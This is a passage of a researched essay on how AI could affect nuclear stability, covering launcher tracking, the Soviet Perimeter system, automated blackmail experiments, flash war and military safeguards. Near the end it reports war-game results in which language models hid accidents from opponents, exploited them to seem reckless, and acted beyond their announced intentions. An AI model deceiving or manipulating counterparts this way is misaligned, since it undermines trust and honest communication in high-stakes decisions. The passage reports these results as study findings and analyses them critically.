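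However, the launchers' chances of survival may not be independent. If one AI system tracks every launcher, a single good decoy design could fool it everywhere, or it could locate them all. Attacking would then be an enormous gamble, but the owner could no longer count on a few launchers surviving by luck.

### Why belief may be enough

The owner of those 20 launchers doesn't know how good the attacker's tracking is. If it thinks that success rates of 90 and 99 per cent are equally likely, it will put its chance of losing every launcher at 47 per cent, even if the true chance is 12 per cent. The attacker can't easily reassure the owner, because proving that the tracking is poor would mean revealing how it works, which would help the owner hide the launchers. The attacker might also prefer to exaggerate how good its tracking is. Fear of losing every launcher makes the owner more likely to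 strike first, whether or not the tracking works.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 RAND Corporation report by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, followed a series of workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security. It concluded that AI could weaken nuclear stability by 2040 even with modest technical progress, in part because of how adversaries might perceive its capabilities. A 2020 SIPRI report led by Vincent Boulanin also warned that military AI could make capabilities and intentions more ambiguous and give states reasons to escalate.

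SIPRI's 2025 paper adds that a state that believes AI now lets its conventional weapons find and destroy nuclear forces may be more willing to try, while its rival has more reason to act first. The researchers think China is probably expanding its nuclear arsenal partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites a projection that China will go from about 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. A larger force is harder to destroy, so the build-up could eventually make Beijing calmer, although it will probably alarm other countries.

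The same paper examines decision-support systems, which organise data for commanders, predict events or recommend actions. They can do well when physics determines the answer, such as where a missile will land. They do worse at inferring what an enemy intends, which is what the two sides misread in Posen's cases. A system that ranks targets by their value in a conventional campaign might put an early-warning radar near the top without flagging its nuclear role, and a commander short of time might approve the list. Designers could instead make the system flag every target connected to nuclear forces, which would help commanders who overlook the problem today. But they would have to know which systems the enemy uses for both nuclear and conventional purposes.

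### From fear to automated retaliation

A government that doubts its forces can survive an attack can respond in several ways besides building more of them. It can plan to launch on warning. In 2019, Acton thought China was considering this, more likely for use in a crisis than every day. But if China depended on its warning system, it would have more to fear from an incidental attack on that system. A government can also authorize officers in advance to retaliate if its leaders are dead, but an officer might then fire by mistake or without good reason. Or it can automate part of the decision.

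The Soviet Union did something close to this with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a more junior official in a protected bunker. Most accounts also describe rockets that would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the missile forces.

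On this account, Perimeter was only semi-automatic, because a person in the bunker still had a part in the launch. The evidence includes interviews with Soviet insiders, such as the retired general Andrian Danilevich, interviewed in 1990. Horowitz notes that people still disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, though he and Schwartz treat its deployment as a fact in their articles.

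Perimeter could have made a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The system also waited for explosions, which are harder to misidentify than a flash on a satellite image. The danger came from rarer combinations of events, such as a nuclear accident while communications were down for some other reason.

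In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States might need its own version, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", and they have since repeated the argument. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave a president too little time to respond before an attack destroys the command system. American missile submarines at sea would probably survive such an attack, so the problem is how to preserve command. More secure communications and a clear line of succession would address that problem with less risk of an unintended launch. Few scholars have supported automation, and American policy requires human control.

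### Automated threats as blackmail

Perimeter was defensive, but Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked whether a state could use a similar system for aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was to create a risk that the state making the threat doesn't fully control, and a machine that launches by itself might create that risk.

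In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, British respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. They read a vague warning first, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. The launch would either be Vladimir Putin's decision or be carried out automatically by an AI system. The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions of the threat. The table compares the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin.

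| Sample | More credible? | More willing to back down? | Greater fear of an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points | No significant difference |

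In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, against 10.9 per cent for the other threat. But the description of the automated threat used in that sample stated outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Later versions omitted that line, and in the second sample the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

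The MPs were the group closest to real decisions. On average they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer was in charge, yet they were less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The effect was small, at 0.18 of a point out of seven.

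In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents readier to back down, but only the first sample clearly showed both effects. They also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, which favoured automation. A real government would find it hard to prove this about software, and its opponent might suspect a hidden override. The experiment shows that some leaders might be tempted to try automated blackmail, but it gives much less evidence about whether it would work in a crisis.

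### Do secure states avoid dangerous AI?

Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI. The logic is that a state that can retaliate anyway gains little from a faster but less reliable system. He calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help answer, but some evidence is already available to compare with his expectation.

The United States mostly fits this pattern. It has a large submarine force, and the general who ran its bomber command said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the new B-21 bomber, especially because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia fits less well because it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously, even though it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and much of it would probably survive an attack. Horowitz attributes this to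 Russia's conventional weakness, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but conventional weakness is a different cause from doubt about its second-strike force.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter's purpose as guaranteeing retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. Even a state that trusts its weapons may therefore automate because it doubts its command system would survive. A larger arsenal also doesn't necessarily make a state's launch policy more cautious. SIPRI's researchers list the United States and Russia as the examples of states ready to launch on warning, while France, with a much smaller force, has no such policy or capability.

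Blackmail doesn't fit the argument either, because a state that automates its threats to win concessions need not feel vulnerable. It may need a secure force, because otherwise its opponent could remove the threat by striking first. Horowitz himself adds that autocrats who distrust their officers may want fewer people involved in carrying out a launch order.

His claim is most convincing for a state deciding how to run its own warning and launch systems. It is less reassuring about AI in conventional forces. A government with a very secure second-strike force might keep people in charge of every nuclear decision and still build an excellent system for tracking a rival's launchers. The rival would then have to decide whether to launch on warning.

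## Flash war: escalation between automated systems

In the naval war that Posen described, leaders would have had weeks to notice that a conventional campaign was destroying their rival's nuclear forces. Automated weapons could shorten that to minutes. If a patrol drone misidentifies a rival's drone and fires, the rival's system may fire back at once, and the two sides may exchange many more shots before an officer on either side has worked out what happened. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compared this kind of flash war to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to make American share prices fall and recover within minutes.

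Two related terms describe how fast a war is fought rather than how it starts. Scharre's Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) reports that Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions. The retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain use "hyperwar" for a war in which people make almost none of the decisions. A government could start either kind of war on purpose, unlike a flash war, which nobody chooses.

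### The crash of 6 May 2010

By that afternoon, American share indices were already more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close. At 2.32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Much of the trading came from high-frequency trading firms, whose algorithms bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the firms passed some 27,000 contracts around in about 15 seconds. The heavy trading therefore did not mean that there were plenty of buyers, as it usually does, but the extra volume made the program sell faster.

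The regulators' report, quoted by TraderPlanet, says the indices fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. Scharre's figure of nearly 10 per cent includes the slower fall earlier in the day. Some shares briefly traded for a cent.

At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, without anyone having to find the cause of the crash. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. Prices began to recover even though the original program kept selling for another six minutes.

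The high-frequency algorithms worked normally and traded much as they had on the previous three days. The trouble came from how they interacted with the selling. People still dispute what set off the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and a regulator said he had helped create the imbalance between buyers and sellers. If so, the crash shows that someone who can predict how algorithms will react can exploit them, and an enemy in wartime would have a strong reason to try.

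### Why nobody can halt a war

In June 2010 regulators approved "circuit breakers" for individual shares, which would stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Smaller crashes continued, and on one day in August 2015 the breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. Still, an exchange can stop every trader at once and cancel absurd trades afterwards. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". A military can program its own weapons to pause, but the enemy's weapons may keep firing, and nobody can reverse losses such as a sunk ship.

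The risk of escalation depends on how strongly each system responds, as well as how fast. Suppose two automated forces each answer an attack in ten seconds, with 20 per cent more shots than they received. If one accidentally fires ten shots, the latest reply after five minutes will be nearly 2,400 shots, ammunition permitting, and a duty officer may still be finding out what happened. If each instead answers with 20 per cent fewer shots, the exchange will die out in under two minutes. Only the second case meets Schelling's condition for a stable balance, which here applies at machine speed. But each side keeps its software secret, so neither can test the two systems together before a crisis.

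### Machine errors and human errors

Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, a battery's computer misclassified a British Tornado as a missile. The operator accepted the classification, and the battery shot down the aircraft, killing its crew. The US Army then kept Patriot batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, another battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, intending only to prepare, but it was in automatic mode, so the switch caused it to fire. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile headed for that aircraft.

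The incident most like the start of a flash war came the day after the Tornado was lost, when a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died. The Patriot unit and the pilot belonged to the same military, so commanders could investigate and give both new orders, but two rivals would have had no common commander to do this.

Scharre argues that human operators kept these failures small because they could stop the system after each mistake. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles, and other batteries with the same software might have done the same.

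People also make mistakes that a machine would not. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain thought it was an Iranian fighter. The Navy's investigation attributed the error to stress and the expectation of an attack, although the displays also made it hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Better automation might have saved the airliner. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook it for an incoming missile, though both aviators ejected safely.

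*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides relied heavily on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. A single game can show how such escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

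A flash war might not need autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined one in which American and Chinese leaders authorised a limited nuclear exchange themselves and afterwards could not be sure what had caused it.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Leaders or their staff may one day ask language models for advice in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how such models behave by having Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself.

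On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended move and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

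Payne also added accidents to the game. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more escalatory, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would move its action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. Only the side whose action was changed was told that it was an accident.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
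| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | Twice, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Once, by choice |

*Wins exclude the games that models played against themselves.*

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when it faced a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its deadline games. In one game about the survival of its regime, it was losing on turn 19 of 20 and chose several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". An accident raised this by three rungs, the most the rules allowed, to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. In another game it chose a final nuclear warning, and an accident raised that by one rung, also to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

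The same accidents would have done far less harm lower on the escalation ladder. An accident that moved the mildest nuclear signal up three rungs would have produced a nuclear threat, with no weapon used against the enemy. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it twice chose to escalate so far that one accident was enough to start it.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none did. Some tried to exploit the accident instead. After one, Gemini reasoned that it now seemed more reckless to its opponent than it was, and that it could use this to secure its gains. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

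Eight of the 30 options were concessions, involving some kind of retreat or surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

### What the 95 per cent figure measures

Many reports of the study said that the models chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats this, though it is sceptical of such research. The figure is actually the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one side reached the rung for limited nuclear use or a higher one, and a single such move in a 40-turn game was enough. Two of the higher rungs are threats rather than strikes, and the count includes moves that accidents had raised to a higher rung.

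Even when read correctly, the figure depends heavily on the game's rules. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The game could not end in a negotiated settlement, so making concessions mostly just delayed defeat. Some of the scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. In one, they were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". This was one of the scenarios with a deadline, so the deadline may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change, as Payne acknowledges.

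The settings also largely explain the number of accidents. If each nuclear-level move carries a 10 per cent risk of an accident, 88 per cent of games with 20 such moves would have at least one. The models' silence after accidents is more informative. Payne describes the opponents' response as a classic error, in which people attribute others' behaviour to character and ignore circumstances. But Claude went beyond its announced intentions in most of its moves at nuclear levels, so an opponent that assumed it had done so on purpose would usually have been right. After so much bluffing, a truthful claim that a move was accidental would have been hard to believe.

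### Other tests of language models

Models appear much less aggressive in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, in which Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend one of five courses of action in a crisis. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. Much of the difference is probably because the benchmark involves a single decision, with no opponent to beat and no score to win.

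The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers put the same escalation question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. An adviser who asked a second time might get a different recommendation. This inconsistency is also a reason for caution about Payne's results, which could owe a lot to chance because they come from only 21 games spread over seven scenarios.

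Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the advice as much as the choice of model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. The game was deliberately amoral and made launching the winning move, so the rates are a poor guide to what models would recommend in a real crisis. The large swings are more worrying, because an official writing a prompt would have no reason to expect them.

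Prompts can also make models more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had one small model play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. But they did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time to the other models. A government might change the prompt if its cautious model kept recommending losing moves.

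### Would a leader ever hand over the decision?

An article in AI Frontiers argues that all this research addresses the wrong danger, because political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives. It adds that autocrats are even less willing to share power than elected leaders. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also notes that American forces used AI to help strike more than 10,000 targets in four weeks during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, but that nobody has linked AI to the decision to go to war.

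This is a strong argument that no language model will be put in charge of a nuclear launch, and Payne says nobody is proposing to do so. Perimeter is a partial exception, but it was meant for a case in which the leaders might already be dead. The argument is much weaker against a flash war, because automated conventional forces could sink ships or destroy radars within minutes, and the leaders would then make the nuclear decision themselves, in a crisis they did not choose. AI Frontiers itself warns that rival military AI systems will probably first meet in a real confrontation, with unpredictable results. The war with Iran did not test this risk, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and the two sides were already fighting.

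### Safeguards

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on targets that commanders did not intend to hit. It requires realistic tests, including against an enemy that adapts. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Operators must be able to tell what state it is in and switch it off. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

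These rules could prevent a repeat of the Patriot accident of 2 April 2003, when the operator did not realise that "ready" meant "fire". Limits on time and area would also restrict how far a malfunctioning weapon could spread a fight. But the directive binds only the United States, and its tests can't include a rival's secret software. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to handle are also exempt from senior review, although they are among the weapons most likely to get into a fast exchange of fire.

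Schelling wanted rivals to prepare means of reassurance in advance, including hotlines. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Scharre points out that in a case like the false alarm of 1983, a denial over the hotline would prove little, because a government that had launched its missiles would also deny it. A call is more convincing if the government calling admits to an accident and visibly pulls back its other forces. The call would probably come too late to stop the first few minutes of a flash war, but it could stop leaders from ordering the next round of attacks.

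An incidents agreement could make the first minutes of a flash war less likely. In 1972, after years of collisions and close calls, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It banned simulated attacks on each other's ships, set out signals for ships manoeuvring close together and provided for regular meetings to discuss incidents. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air. Such an agreement could specify, for example, how close a drone may come to a rival's ship and how it should respond to a warning.

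Such rules would be easiest to enforce where a breach is visible. A captain can see that a drone has come too close, but not whether a person is controlling it or what its software will do next. The drone's owner could also change the software quickly. A government might attack on purpose and blame a malfunction. Regular meetings would give both sides a record of earlier malfunctions to check that claim against, but they probably couldn't do so until the shooting had stopped.
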